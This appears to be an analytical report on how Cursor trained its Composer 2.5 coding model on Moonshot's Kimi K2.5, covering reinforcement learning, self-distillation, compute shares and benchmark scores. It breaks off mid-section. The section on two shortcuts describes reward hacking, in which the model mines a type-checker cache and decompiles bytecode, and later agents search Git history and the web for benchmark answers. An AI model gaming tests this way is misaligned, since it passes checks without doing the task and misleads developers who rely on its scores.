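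Some developers on Hacker News welcomed the Kimi base in itself. One thought the trend to watch was the growing use of open-weight models as the base for commercial products, where a company with its own harness could train them to fit it. For people who want open models to succeed, it is good news that a popular American product names a Chinese open-weight model as its base, and whether Cursor also published its datasets matters less.

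AI Tech Connect found Cursor unusually transparent about its training recipe, but the article's summary of that recipe doesn't match the launch post. The summary begins with supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate worked examples) on Cursor's internal task data. The launch post mentions no such stage, and it describes continued pretraining, which the summary omits.

Coverage of the reward hacking also departed from what Cursor wrote. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, on DevOps.com, reported that Cursor had "identified and corrected" the shortcuts. Cursor had claimed only to "find and diagnose" them. It may also have corrected them, but it did not say so, and a customer would want to know. Handy AI described the episodes as deliberate research into reward hacking, whereas Cursor had presented them as an unexpected result of training on so many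 synthetic tasks.

AI Tech Connect's praise is compatible with Handy AI's complaint about the system card, because Cursor was open about its engineering but published nothing about risks. A developer who wants to train a similar model would learn a good deal from the post, but a security officer deciding whether to allow the model to work on a company's code would learn little beyond the fact that it sometimes finds clever ways around an obstacle.

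### A smaller dispute than in March

In March, news coverage focused on Cursor's failure to name the base model of Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) was still covering Cursor's admission on 23 March, and VentureBeat made the accusation in a title, *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. By May, the base model of Composer 2.5 was treated as a routine specification. Artificial Analysis gave it one line under "Model details", above the price.

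The Hacker News threads from March and May are hard to compare, so their numbers are weak evidence against this. mirzap's thread in March had 218 points, the site's measure of readers' votes, and 105 comments after about six hours, and it probably kept growing. *Cursor Introduces Composer 2.5 with Major AI-Powered Coding Upgrade* (Abhay's KB, 2026) gives 217 points and 168 comments for the thread on Composer 2.5, as of 19 May. People went to the March thread because its title revealed the base model. The May thread was about a product launch, and much of it concerned prices, the constant changes to Cursor's editor, the partnership with SpaceXAI and whether Claude Code was better value.

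When commenters discussed the base model in May, they were often still arguing about what had happened in March. One recalled that Kimi's licence required some users to give credit, and others returned to the Fireworks arrangement and the deleted posts. Cursor's new statement did not settle that argument, but it gave no one a reason to start a new one about Composer 2.5.

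## How Cursor says it trained Composer 2.5

In its launch post for Composer 2.5, Cursor mainly described changes to how it had trained Composer 2, and these are hard to follow without knowing the earlier method.

### The recipe for Composer 2

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes three phases of continued pretraining for Composer 2. Most of the computation went into the first, in which the model learned to predict code in sequences of about 32,000 tokens. A shorter second phase raised the length to 256,000 tokens so that the model could use material from much earlier in a long session. Longer sequences take more computation per token, so it makes sense to leave them until late. The last phase was a short round of supervised fine-tuning on particular coding tasks. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the code training was almost on the scale of pretraining, but neither Cassano nor the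 report gave a token count.

During the same stage, Cursor trained extra layers to predict several tokens ahead. The main model can check a batch of predicted tokens faster than it can write them one by one, so accurate predictions speed up the product. Cursor trained these layers to match the main model's probabilities, a method called self-distillation, which it gave a larger role in Composer 2.5.

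For reinforcement learning, Cursor ran the model in a close copy of its product. A duplicate of Cursor's servers handled functions such as code search, and each coding environment ran in its own virtual machine. Cursor deliberately made a few things different, such as restricting internet access and, in some environments, checking the model's tool calls more strictly than in the product. Cassano said the copy had to be close because a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment, and it then tries tricks to get a higher reward.

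A simulated session may take five to ten minutes or longer. If the computers that update the model waited for every session in a batch to finish, half the hardware would sit idle, Dzhulgakov said in the same podcast. Cursor therefore used asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which some machines produce rollouts while others compute updates from the rollouts that have already arrived. The drawback is that the model may have changed by the time a rollout finishes. Cursor reduced this mismatch by sending out new parameters after every training step, even to machines in the middle of a rollout. Dzhulgakov estimated that the method loses a few percent through imperfect updates but gains far more by keeping the GPUs busy.

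Cursor scored each rollout against others for the same task, using the advantage formula given earlier. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used version of this method, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor left out this step because it can penalize slight untidiness more than failure. For example, if four attempts all solve a task but one is slightly untidy, it might earn 0.98 while the others earn 1. Its reward is only 0.015 below the average, but dividing by the very small standard deviation makes its advantage −1.73. In a group where two attempts succeed and two fail outright, each failure gets −1.

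Long tasks can also exceed the amount of text Composer 2 can take in at once. When that happens, the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Cursor applied the final reward to the summaries as well as to the rest of the rollout, so training favoured summaries that preserved what the model needed later.

Besides rewarding correct code, Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool calls, such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. It added others when the model developed bad habits. At one point the model began to put long stretches of its reasoning into code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

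Cursor also subtracted a penalty for effort:

*C*(*x*) = [(1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)]

Here *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in the rollout, and *k* and *q* control the shape of the curve. The slope is 1/(1 + *kx*)^*q*. If *k* and *q* are positive, the penalty keeps rising as *x* grows, but each additional unit of *x* adds less to the penalty than the one before.

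Cursor hasn't published its values for *k* and *q*. If, for example, *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + *x*) − 1). Going from 0 to 3 units of effort then adds 2 points to the penalty, while going from 99 to 102 adds about 0.3. The formula therefore penalizes a model heavily for wasting effort on a one-line fix, but barely at all for taking a few extra steps in a very long job. Cursor reports that the model learned to save time in response, for instance by making several tool calls in parallel.

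### Feedback at the point of the mistake

A single reward for a whole rollout is poorly suited to correcting one step. Suppose the model makes 200 tool calls, one of them to a tool that does not exist, then recovers and passes the tests. If the rollout's reward is 1 and the average for its group is 0.5, its advantage is +0.5, and the usual method applies that number to every token the model wrote. Training then makes the bad call more likely, along with the 199 good ones. Over many rollouts the effect should reverse, because attempts with bad calls will do slightly worse on average, but the signal is faint. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. A penalty for poor tool calls helps only partly if it is also added to the score for the whole rollout.

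Cursor addressed the problem in Composer 2.5 with what it calls targeted textual feedback. In its example of the missing tool, the method works as follows:

1. The model attempts the task without help. It calls the missing tool, gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on.
2. Cursor takes the message with the bad call and inserts a short hint into the context at that point: "Reminder: Available tools…", followed by a list.
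3. The model with the hint in its context serves as the teacher. It gives the missing tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one.
4. The same model with the original context serves as the student. Training adjusts the parameters so that the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's, for that turn only.
5. The rollout as a whole still counts towards ordinary reinforcement learning.

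The teacher differs from the student only because it has been given a hint, and the aim is for the finished model to behave as if it had received one too. In Cursor's example, the student keeps working after the error and never sees the hint, so TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) is misleading when it describes a training system that pauses the sequence, inserts the hint and then resumes.

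Some invented numbers show what the adjustment does. At the moment of choosing a tool, the probabilities might be:

| Choice | Student, without the hint | Teacher, with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The missing tool | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| The right tool | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Cursor measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q*, this is the sum of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over all the choices, in units called nats. The result depends on which set comes first:

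KL(student‖teacher) = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.05) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.85) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.10) ≈ 1.18

KL(teacher‖student) = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.60) + 0.85 ln(0.85/0.30) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.10) ≈ 0.76

Both orderings give zero loss when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the target is the same, but they weight the gaps between the two models differently. With the student first, each gap is weighted by the student's probability, and most of the loss comes from the student assigning high probability to a tool to which the teacher assigns low probability. With the teacher first, most of it comes from the student assigning too little probability to the teacher's most likely tool.

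Cursor did not state the direction of its "KL loss". It wrote only that the loss moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, which fits either order. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, tried both orders in a similar method for coding agents and found a modest difference on a small model. The model, with 4 billion parameters, solved an average of 47.9% of the tasks on three benchmarks with the student first and 46.7% with the teacher first. Anyone copying Cursor's method would have to guess which order to use.

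### The papers in the footnote

*Composer 2.5 Recipe → Replication Framework* (2026), an outsider's plan for reproducing the training, lists three papers in the footnote to Cursor's description of the method. TechTalks counted only two. The three papers all use a single model as both teacher and student, but they give the teacher different kinds of help.

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, by Zhao and colleagues, the teacher has access to privileged information such as the correct answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, 2026), it receives a demonstration of the task. The method in the second paper is meant to teach a model new skills without making it forget old ones, and it caused substantially less forgetting than ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

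The third paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), is the closest to what Cursor described. Its teacher received feedback from the environment, such as the error message from a failed program, and then reassessed the student's original attempt token by token. On a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It needed only a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final result. The benefit grew with model size, which is encouraging for a model as large as Composer.

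However, the paper does not establish the direction of Cursor's loss. Hübotter and colleagues' basic formula puts the student first, but they found training more stable with a symmetric measure, which treats the two sets of probabilities alike. Their method also corrects the whole answer, whereas Cursor's corrects a single turn. According to *Composer 2.5 Recipe → Replication Framework*, Cursor cited the papers as background, not as a specification of what it did.

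Luo and colleagues' paper appeared in October, five months after Composer 2.5, and its setting is much more like Cursor's. Their agents work in real repositories for up to 200 turns. After a failed rollout, the researchers prepare a general reminder for the whole task and local ones for particular moments. The teacher sees a local reminder only while assessing the next turn. The complete training raised the model's average score from 36.6% to 47.9%. Two initial rounds of supervised training brought the score to 41.6%, and the reminders, together with reinforcement of successful attempts, added the last 6.3 points.

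These results make it believable that hints helped Composer 2.5, but they can't show how much.

The example of a missing tool is also an easy case. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), which presents a similar method, warns that its method works best for errors a model can recognize afterwards, such as malformed tool calls. Calling a missing tool produces an error message, and the correct list of tools is available. But Cursor says it also used textual feedback for coding style and communication, where there is no error message and people may disagree about what would have been better.

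Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* adds that the form of the feedback matters a great deal. If the hint doesn't follow the model's own reasoning step by step, the model may learn the style of the assisted answer but not the reasoning. That would do little harm when Cursor wants to change the model's tone, but it would be a real weakness if Cursor used hints to correct faulty reasoning about code.

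Training this way also risks damaging skills the model already has. *Denser neq Better* found that the method of Hübotter and colleagues caused much more forgetting than GRPO when researchers trained a model on one task after another. Cursor may have reduced this risk by correcting one turn at a time and keeping the ordinary reward, but it reported no measurements of forgetting.

### Who or what writes the hints

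*Composer 2.5 Recipe → Replication Framework* calls the source of the hints the most important open question for reproducing the method. A fixed template could produce a list of available tools, but a person or a model would have to notice that an explanation was confusing and write a comment on it.

The training would be largely self-contained if Cursor used its own model for this, but a competitor's model would have passed some of its judgment into Composer through the hints. Nothing Cursor has published suggests it used a competitor's model, though outsiders can't rule it out.

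Lee Robinson described the method again in a talk at a developers' conference, transcribed in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). He said Cursor can use "a teacher" or "the same model" with a hint. Taken literally, the remark allows for a separate teacher, which the launch post does not mention, but Robinson may only have been simplifying. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that several large laboratories train a specialist version of a model for each subject and then use the specialists to teach a single student. It presents Composer 2.5 as the case in which the teacher and the student are the same model.

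Even then, Cursor would have had to decide which version of the model should teach, since the parameters change throughout training. Luo and colleagues got their best results by copying the student into the teacher at four evenly spaced points. When teacher and student shared the same parameters at every step, the results were the worst of all the schedules they tried. The published methods can be compared with Cursor's account point by point:

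| Detail | Hübotter and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the help | Output from the environment, or a successful attempt | Reminders made from the task, the rollout and the test results | One example of a hint, but no source |
| Part of the attempt that training corrects | The whole answer | All the model's turns in a failed rollout | The faulty turn |
| Order in the KL loss | Student first, later a symmetric measure | Student first | Not stated |
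| Version of the model that teaches | A slowly changing version | A copy of the student, renewed four times | Not stated |
| Comparison with other training methods | Yes | Yes | None published |

### Making tasks by deleting features

During the run, Composer began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected harder ones and created new ones, which is why the number of synthetic tasks increased 25-fold.

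Cursor described one of its methods, feature deletion, which starts with a codebase that has a large set of tests. An agent removes the code for one feature while keeping the rest of the software working. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests for it determine the reward.

AI Engineer illustrates this with a function that adds up the prices in a shopping cart. One test checks that an empty cart totals zero, and another that two items at $12.50 and one at $3 total $28. Deleting the function makes both tests fail, and the model earns the reward by writing code that makes them pass, even if it differs from the original. A real task would involve a much larger application.

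Deleting existing features from codebases is a sensible way to produce many tasks. Each task has at least one solution, because the feature existed before, and a program can mark the result without a person or another model. However, a model can pass the tests with a poor implementation if they are not thorough, and Cursor did not report how it chose codebases or how it checked that the tests covered the deleted feature.

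Cursor wrote in the post that its synthetic tasks were "grounded in real codebases". In the later talk, Robinson described generating a complex application and then deleting part of it. These may be different methods, since Cursor says it used several, or Robinson may have been talking about newer work.

### Two shortcuts the model found

Cursor reported two cases of reward hacking in which Composer 2.5 found leftover information about a deleted feature. Deleting a feature completely is difficult because software stores copies of information about itself in unexpected places.

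The first involved a Python type checker, a program that looks for mismatches in the kinds of data that functions accept and return. Type checkers store their findings in a cache to avoid repeating work. In Cursor's example, a function had been deleted but the cache remained. The model worked out the cache's format and recovered the function's signature, which describes what the function takes and returns.

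In the other case, the model found Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program. It decompiled the bytecode into readable code and used that to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library.

The model may not have gotten a complete answer in either case. A function's signature doesn't include its body, and a programmer without documentation might reasonably decompile a library. But if searching for leftovers is rewarded often enough, the model learns to do it, and a customer's project usually won't contain remnants of the feature the customer wants built.

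Cursor said it found these episodes with "agentic monitoring tools", presumably AI agents that read through rollouts, but it did not describe the tools. The two cases show that the tools can catch an elaborate workaround, but not how many they missed.

Robinson described more cases in the talk, from the training of a later model. Agents looked through a project's Git history, the record of earlier versions of its code, for part or all of a solution. They also searched the internet for copies of public benchmarks that contained the answers. Cursor then removed the Git history before a test and restored it afterwards, and limited the websites an agent could reach.

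Robinson said these small changes noticeably affected the scores of Cursor's models and others, but he gave no figures. He also did not say whether Cursor had used the same controls when it measured Composer 2.5 on public benchmarks. This leaves some doubt about how far Composer 2.5's benchmark scores reflect programming skill, though the same doubt applies to other companies' models if they were tested without such controls.

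### A different optimizer

The last technical part of the launch post is about Muon, the optimizer Cursor used for continued pretraining. An optimizer updates a model's parameters using gradients, which indicate how a change in each parameter would affect the loss. AdamW, the optimizer in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, scales each parameter's update according to that parameter's recent gradients, whereas Muon computes the update for a whole matrix of parameters together.

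Muon first forms a running average of recent gradients. This average is a matrix *M* that can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of the update in each of several independent directions. Muon replaces *M* with approximately *UV*ᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal. If the average is a hundred times stronger in one direction than in another, the update moves about equally far in both. The weaker direction may reflect something rare but useful in the data that would otherwise have little effect on the update. Muon computes the approximation with a procedure called Newton–Schulz, which uses repeated matrix multiplication, an operation GPUs do quickly.

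No single GPU can hold Cursor's trillion-parameter model, so each stores only pieces of it, called shards. But Muon needs complete matrices, so the GPUs exchange shards, carry out the calculation and return the results. They process other matrices while data is in transit.

Cursor also used separate layouts for the experts and for the rest of the model. The experts contain most of the parameters, so it spread them over many GPUs. It kept the other parameters within smaller groups of GPUs, often in one machine or rack, to avoid sending them over long distances. With two layouts, eight GPUs can divide a long sequence into two parts and the experts into eight. A single layout would need sixteen GPUs, because the two divisions would multiply.

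The *Composer 2 Technical Report* had already described separate layouts, with the same division by two and by eight for continued pretraining. Muon is more clearly a change from Composer 2, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* omits it from its list of what Cursor added to the Composer 2 recipe.

If Cursor used AdamW for Composer 2's continued pretraining and Muon for Composer 2.5's, it must have done at least some of this training again, though it did not say so. It may have repeated the whole stage starting from Kimi K2.5, or added more training to what it had already done for Composer 2. These options could take very different amounts of compute, and so change Cursor's share of the total. Cursor did not disclose how many tokens it used in this stage for either model.

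### Could an outsider reproduce or check it?

An experienced team could build something similar to Cursor's methods but could not rebuild Composer 2.5. *Composer 2.5 Recipe → Replication Framework* suggests where the difficulty lies. It proposes adapting published code for the loss and writing fixed hints for three common errors: a missing tool, badly formatted arguments and arguments of the wrong type. It leaves hints about style and communication to a later version, in which another model would write them. It skips continued pretraining by starting with a smaller model that can already code.

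It is easy to fill gaps in the newer post with details from the older report, as the same document does. It marks as confirmed that Cursor used mostly code for the continued pretraining of Composer 2.5, but the passage it cites only names the optimizer. The claim is probably true, though the evidence for it comes from the Composer 2 report.

Rush introduced the older report as covering "the full training process". It does cover every stage, but it omits the learning rates (which set the size of each update), the number of tokens, and the settings of the length penalty. Another laboratory could learn a great deal from the report but would still need many expensive experiments to find values that worked. To reproduce Composer 2.5, it would also have to work out where the hints came from.

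Anyone with a subscription could give Composer 2.5 a few hundred tasks and count how often it calls a tool that doesn't exist. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on their own model and found that errors in its working process fell from 446 to 222 over 200 tasks. A low count for Composer 2.5 would be good news for customers, but only Cursor could find out whether textual feedback caused it, by training the same model without the hints.

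Outsiders also can't be sure that the model they test is the one Cursor described. In a separate post on what it calls real-time reinforcement learning, Cursor said it can retrain Composer on signals from users in about five hours and release an improved checkpoint several times a day. The launch post for Composer 2.5 does not mention this practice. If Cursor applied it to Composer 2.5, people who tested the model a week apart may have tested different parameters under the same name.

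Elon Musk said that part of Composer 2.5's training ran on Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's computing cluster. In the launch post, Cursor mentioned Colossus 2 only in connection with the larger model it was training from scratch. Musk was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in linking a popular model to his company's computers. The timing would have allowed it, since AI Engineer dates the announcement of the partnership to 21 April, almost four weeks before the launch. Cursor has not said which stage ran there, or how much of it, and tests of the finished model can't reveal where it was trained.

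## How much of Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own work

On its product page, Cursor describes Composer 2.5 as having "an open base with proprietary intelligence". Its evidence there is a chart of the computation that went into the model. Together with what the company has reported about benchmark results, the claim amounts to a short argument:

1. Most of the computation behind the model was Cursor's.
2. The model's results differ greatly from those of Kimi K2.5.
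3. Therefore the model is substantially Cursor's own work.

The first premise supports the conclusion only if whoever does most of the computation also contributes most of the model's ability. The second premise doesn't require that assumption, but it depends on scores that come mostly from Cursor.

### What the 85% covers

In March, Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute, which Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) restates as a split of 1/4 to 3/4. Cursor's chart for Composer 2.5 has three bars, labeled "Kimi K2", "Kimi K2.5" and "Composer training and RL". Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5* (2026) and BestHub both read the values as 7.5%, 7.5% and 85%. Kimi K2 has its own bar because Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 further.

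Fireworks AI, Cursor's contractor, described the whole 85% as reinforcement learning. Cursor's label and caption include other training in the figure, and so does The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. That other training could be a large share, since Cassano described the continued pretraining of Composer 2 as almost pretraining in scale. Cursor hasn't divided the 85% between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how large each was.

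The two percentages allow a rough comparison between the models. If the base took 1 unit of compute, Composer 2 took 4 in total and Composer 2.5 took 6.7, so Cursor's own part nearly doubled, from 3 to 5.7. This assumes that Robinson counted both Kimi K2 and the further training for K2.5 as the base. If he counted only the K2.5 stage, Cursor's part was 1.5 for Composer 2 and almost quadrupled for Composer 2.5. If Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on top of the finished Composer 2, some of the 5.7 is work it had already done for the earlier model.

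On any of these readings, compute grew far less than the number of synthetic tasks, which rose 25-fold. Suppose Cursor's compute went from 3 to 5.7 and the average synthetic task used the same amount of compute for both models. Synthetic tasks then took at most about 8% of Cursor's compute for Composer 2, so the "25x" increase in the launch post probably started from a small number.

It's also unclear what Cursor counted as training. In the talk transcribed by AI Engineer, Robinson listed many other uses of compute at the company, including generating tasks, running models as judges, testing checkpoints and trying out research ideas. The chart's label suggests that Cursor left most of these out. But Cursor didn't say whether the 85% includes generating the rollouts that the model learns from. By Cassano's estimate, that step takes about a third as much compute as the training itself.

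### An estimate in FLOP

Researchers usually measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. A common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. Cassano used the same ratio in the Sequoia Capital podcast when he counted training as three forward passes.

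Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), gives the base model's size as 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text, then trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images to make K2.5. Cursor has not published its own token counts, so its part has to be estimated from the 85% figure.

| Part of the training | Tokens | Estimated FLOP |
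|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Further pretraining for Kimi K2.5 | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's training | Not disclosed | 3.3 × 10²⁵, if the 85% is right |
| Total | | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The formula gives equal values for the two Moonshot stages, and the two Kimi bars in Cursor's chart are also equal. Cursor may well have used this formula with Moonshot's published figures. That makes the small bars believable but doesn't help confirm the large one.

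The formula leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning. Moonshot published the post-trained model, which had already been through reinforcement learning on coding and agent tasks, among others. If Cursor counted its own reinforcement learning and ignored Moonshot's, the chart overstates Cursor's share. Only a huge omission would overturn the first premise, though. Even if Moonshot's reinforcement learning had used as much compute as all its pretraining, Cursor's share would still be about 74%.

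Cursor could plausibly have performed 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the two months between releasing Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Cassano said that Cursor has tens of thousands of GPUs. If 10,000 of them each sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, an assumed but realistic rate for recent hardware, the work would take about 38 days.

Under the simple formula, Cursor's share would equal about 170 trillion training tokens, more than five times what Moonshot used for K2 and K2.5 together. The true number is almost certainly much lower, because the formula ignores the compute needed to compare each token with the earlier ones in its sequence. That compute is small for the 4,096-token sequences Moonshot used in most of its pretraining, but Cursor's rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor could settle the matter by publishing its token counts and sequence lengths.

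In a launch-day post, *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, Elie Bakouch (elie, 2026) compared Composer 2.5's budget to pretraining a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens. By the formula, this would take 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1.75 times the total in the table, which is fairly close for estimates made from so little information. The two estimates would agree if the base had taken 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 5.8 × 10²⁴. Both totals exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that appears in AI legislation.

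Neither total includes the experiments that come before a final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. The figure was 12.3% for Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, and 22.6% for MiniMax, another Chinese developer. If Moonshot resembled Z.ai, the research behind Kimi would have taken about eight times the compute in the two small bars, more than Cursor's 85%.

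That comparison is unfair to Cursor unless it also counts Cursor's own experiments. But Cursor did not have to repeat Moonshot's, because by downloading the parameters it benefited from every failed experiment that had taught Moonshot how to train them. A chart of final training runs leaves out this contribution from Moonshot.

### Why 85% of the compute is not 85% of the ability

Build Fast with AI took the 85% to mean that Cursor's own work accounts for most of Composer 2.5's performance. This would follow only if each unit of compute added the same amount of ability, and Cursor's staff describe diminishing returns. Cassano said that in reinforcement learning a model gets very good very quickly at first, but further improvement then takes a lot of compute. In continued pretraining, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the loss on Cursor's code fell log-linearly, so each doubling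 of the training brought roughly the same reduction.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gains one unit of ability whenever its training compute rises tenfold, starting from 10²¹ FLOP. On the estimates above, Moonshot would have contributed 3.8 units and Cursor 0.8, so Cursor's 85% of the compute would account for 18% of the ability. If the count starts from 10²³ FLOP instead, Cursor's share of the ability rises to 32%. The data don't favour either starting point, so neither percentage means much, and neither does the 85% if it is read as a measure of ability.

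Credit for the model is hard to divide between Cursor and Moonshot because the success of Cursor's training depended on Moonshot's earlier work. A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on tasks where every attempt fails, so Cursor's compute would have been wasted on a model that had never learned to program.

Moonshot also spent part of its compute on images, which was less useful to Cursor because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists text as Composer 2.5's only input. This part may still have helped, since *Kimi K2.5* reports that reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised the model's scores on text-only tests, for example from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

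A more useful question is whether Cursor gave the model new abilities or made it use Kimi's existing abilities more reliably. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. Dzhulgakov also described it as sharpening behaviour, with knowledge coming mainly from the earlier stages of training. If reinforcement learning did only this, the average score should rise while the best-of-*K* score, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds, stays about the same.

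Cursor found that both rose during Composer 2's training. It cautiously concluded that reinforcement learning was also increasing the range of problems the model could solve.

The evidence is good but not decisive, because the best-of-*K* score can also rise through sharpening. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. If training raises its success rate to 20%, that chance becomes 97%, even though the model could already solve the problem. A much larger *K* would make the test stricter. The test also covers only reinforcement learning, and Cursor's continued pretraining could separately have added knowledge.

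### Scores for the base and for Composer

The second premise is easier to test because the *Composer 2 Technical Report* includes Kimi K2.5's scores from Cursor's own runs, along with Moonshot's scores where available. The table adds Composer 2.5's scores from Cursor's product page.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
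| CursorBench, version of March 2026 | 36.0% | – | 61.3% | – |
| CursorBench v3.1, with harder tasks | – | – | 52.2% | 63.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 79.8% |

In Cursor's own runs, Composer 2 beat its base by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Against Moonshot's figures for the base, the lead shrinks to 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

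Kimi's two scores differ because benchmark scores depend on the harness and instructions as well as the model. For SWE-bench, Cursor gave each model the bug description, preceded by "please solve this github issue", and no instructions to write or run tests. Other models also scored lower this way than in their makers' reports, GLM-5 by 6.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.0. On Terminal-Bench, however, GLM-5 scored 59.6% in Cursor's harness and 56.2% in its maker's report, so Cursor's setup did not always lower outside models' scores.

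Running both models in one harness, which gives the 8.6-point gap, comes closer to isolating the effect of Cursor's training. But Cursor had trained Composer in that harness and Moonshot had not trained Kimi there, so some of the gap may reflect familiarity with the tools. The 0.7-point gap is more useful to a programmer choosing between the two models, each in the setup that suits it. Cursor took the less flattering view in its report, calling the two models' performance on SWE-bench Multilingual similar and claiming a considerable improvement only on Terminal-Bench.

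So the second premise was doubtful for Composer 2 on one of the three tests. It is much stronger for Composer 2.5, which beat even Moonshot's figures for Kimi by 18.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The improvement over Composer 2 is even better evidence of Cursor's contribution. Both models derive from the same Kimi checkpoint, so Moonshot's work can't explain why Composer 2.5 scored 11.0 points higher on CursorBench, 7.6 higher on Terminal-Bench and 6.1 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. Those gains came from Cursor's work, unless the newer model was just better at finding leaked answers.

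### An independent test

Outside measurements also show an improvement, though it is distributed differently. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) gave the model 62 on the firm's Coding Agent Index, up from 48 for Composer 2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, both at high effort settings. The figures in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* differ slightly but give the same order.

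The index was then the average of three tests, and nearly all the improvement came from one of them:

| Component of the index | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA (difficult changes to real projects) | 12% | 47% |
| Terminal-Bench v2 | 64% | 66% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about a codebase) | 69% | 72% |

On the hard tasks, Composer 2.5 came level with Opus 4.7, which fits Cursor's account that the training concentrated on harder problems and longer work. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the firm measured a gain of 2 points where Cursor had reported 7.6. The two used different setups, so both results could be right. Robinson later called the 14-point rise on Artificial Analysis "pretty modest", which understates it.

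The index has since changed too much for these scores to be compared with current ones. Version 2.1 of the index uses a new software engineering test and a later version of Terminal-Bench, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

Artificial Analysis also found that Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.07 per task in the standard version and $0.44 in the fast one, compared with $4.10 for Opus 4.7 and $4.82 for GPT-5.5. This low price, which Cursor emphasizes, is probably Composer's best selling point. Cursor contributed to it by training the model to avoid wasted effort, but it is also partly a result of Moonshot's mixture-of-experts design.

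Another way to judge Cursor's contribution is to compare Composer 2.5 with Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's own successor to K2.5. This would show how far Cursor had got relative to Moonshot, which made the base model. Cursor's benchmark table for Composer 2.5 includes neither Kimi model. *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* reports that K2.6 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, against 60 for GPT-5.5. That index combines ten tests of general work, so the 54 can't be compared with Composer 2.5's 62 for coding.

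Build Fast with AI nevertheless called staying with K2.5 a deliberate choice, and thought Cursor's results suggested it was working. The results show that more training improved a model built on K2.5. To show that K2.5 was the better choice, Cursor would have had to give K2.6 the same training and compare the two.

On this evidence, Cursor's conclusion is right, though the scores support it better than the 85% figure does. Cursor turned a capable open model into a considerably better coding agent. The architecture, the tokenizer and much of the general knowledge remained Moonshot's, so "substantially its own" is accurate only if it isn't taken to include them.

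### Why outsiders can't check CursorBench

Composer 2's biggest lead over Kimi was on CursorBench, which is also the test that outsiders can examine least.

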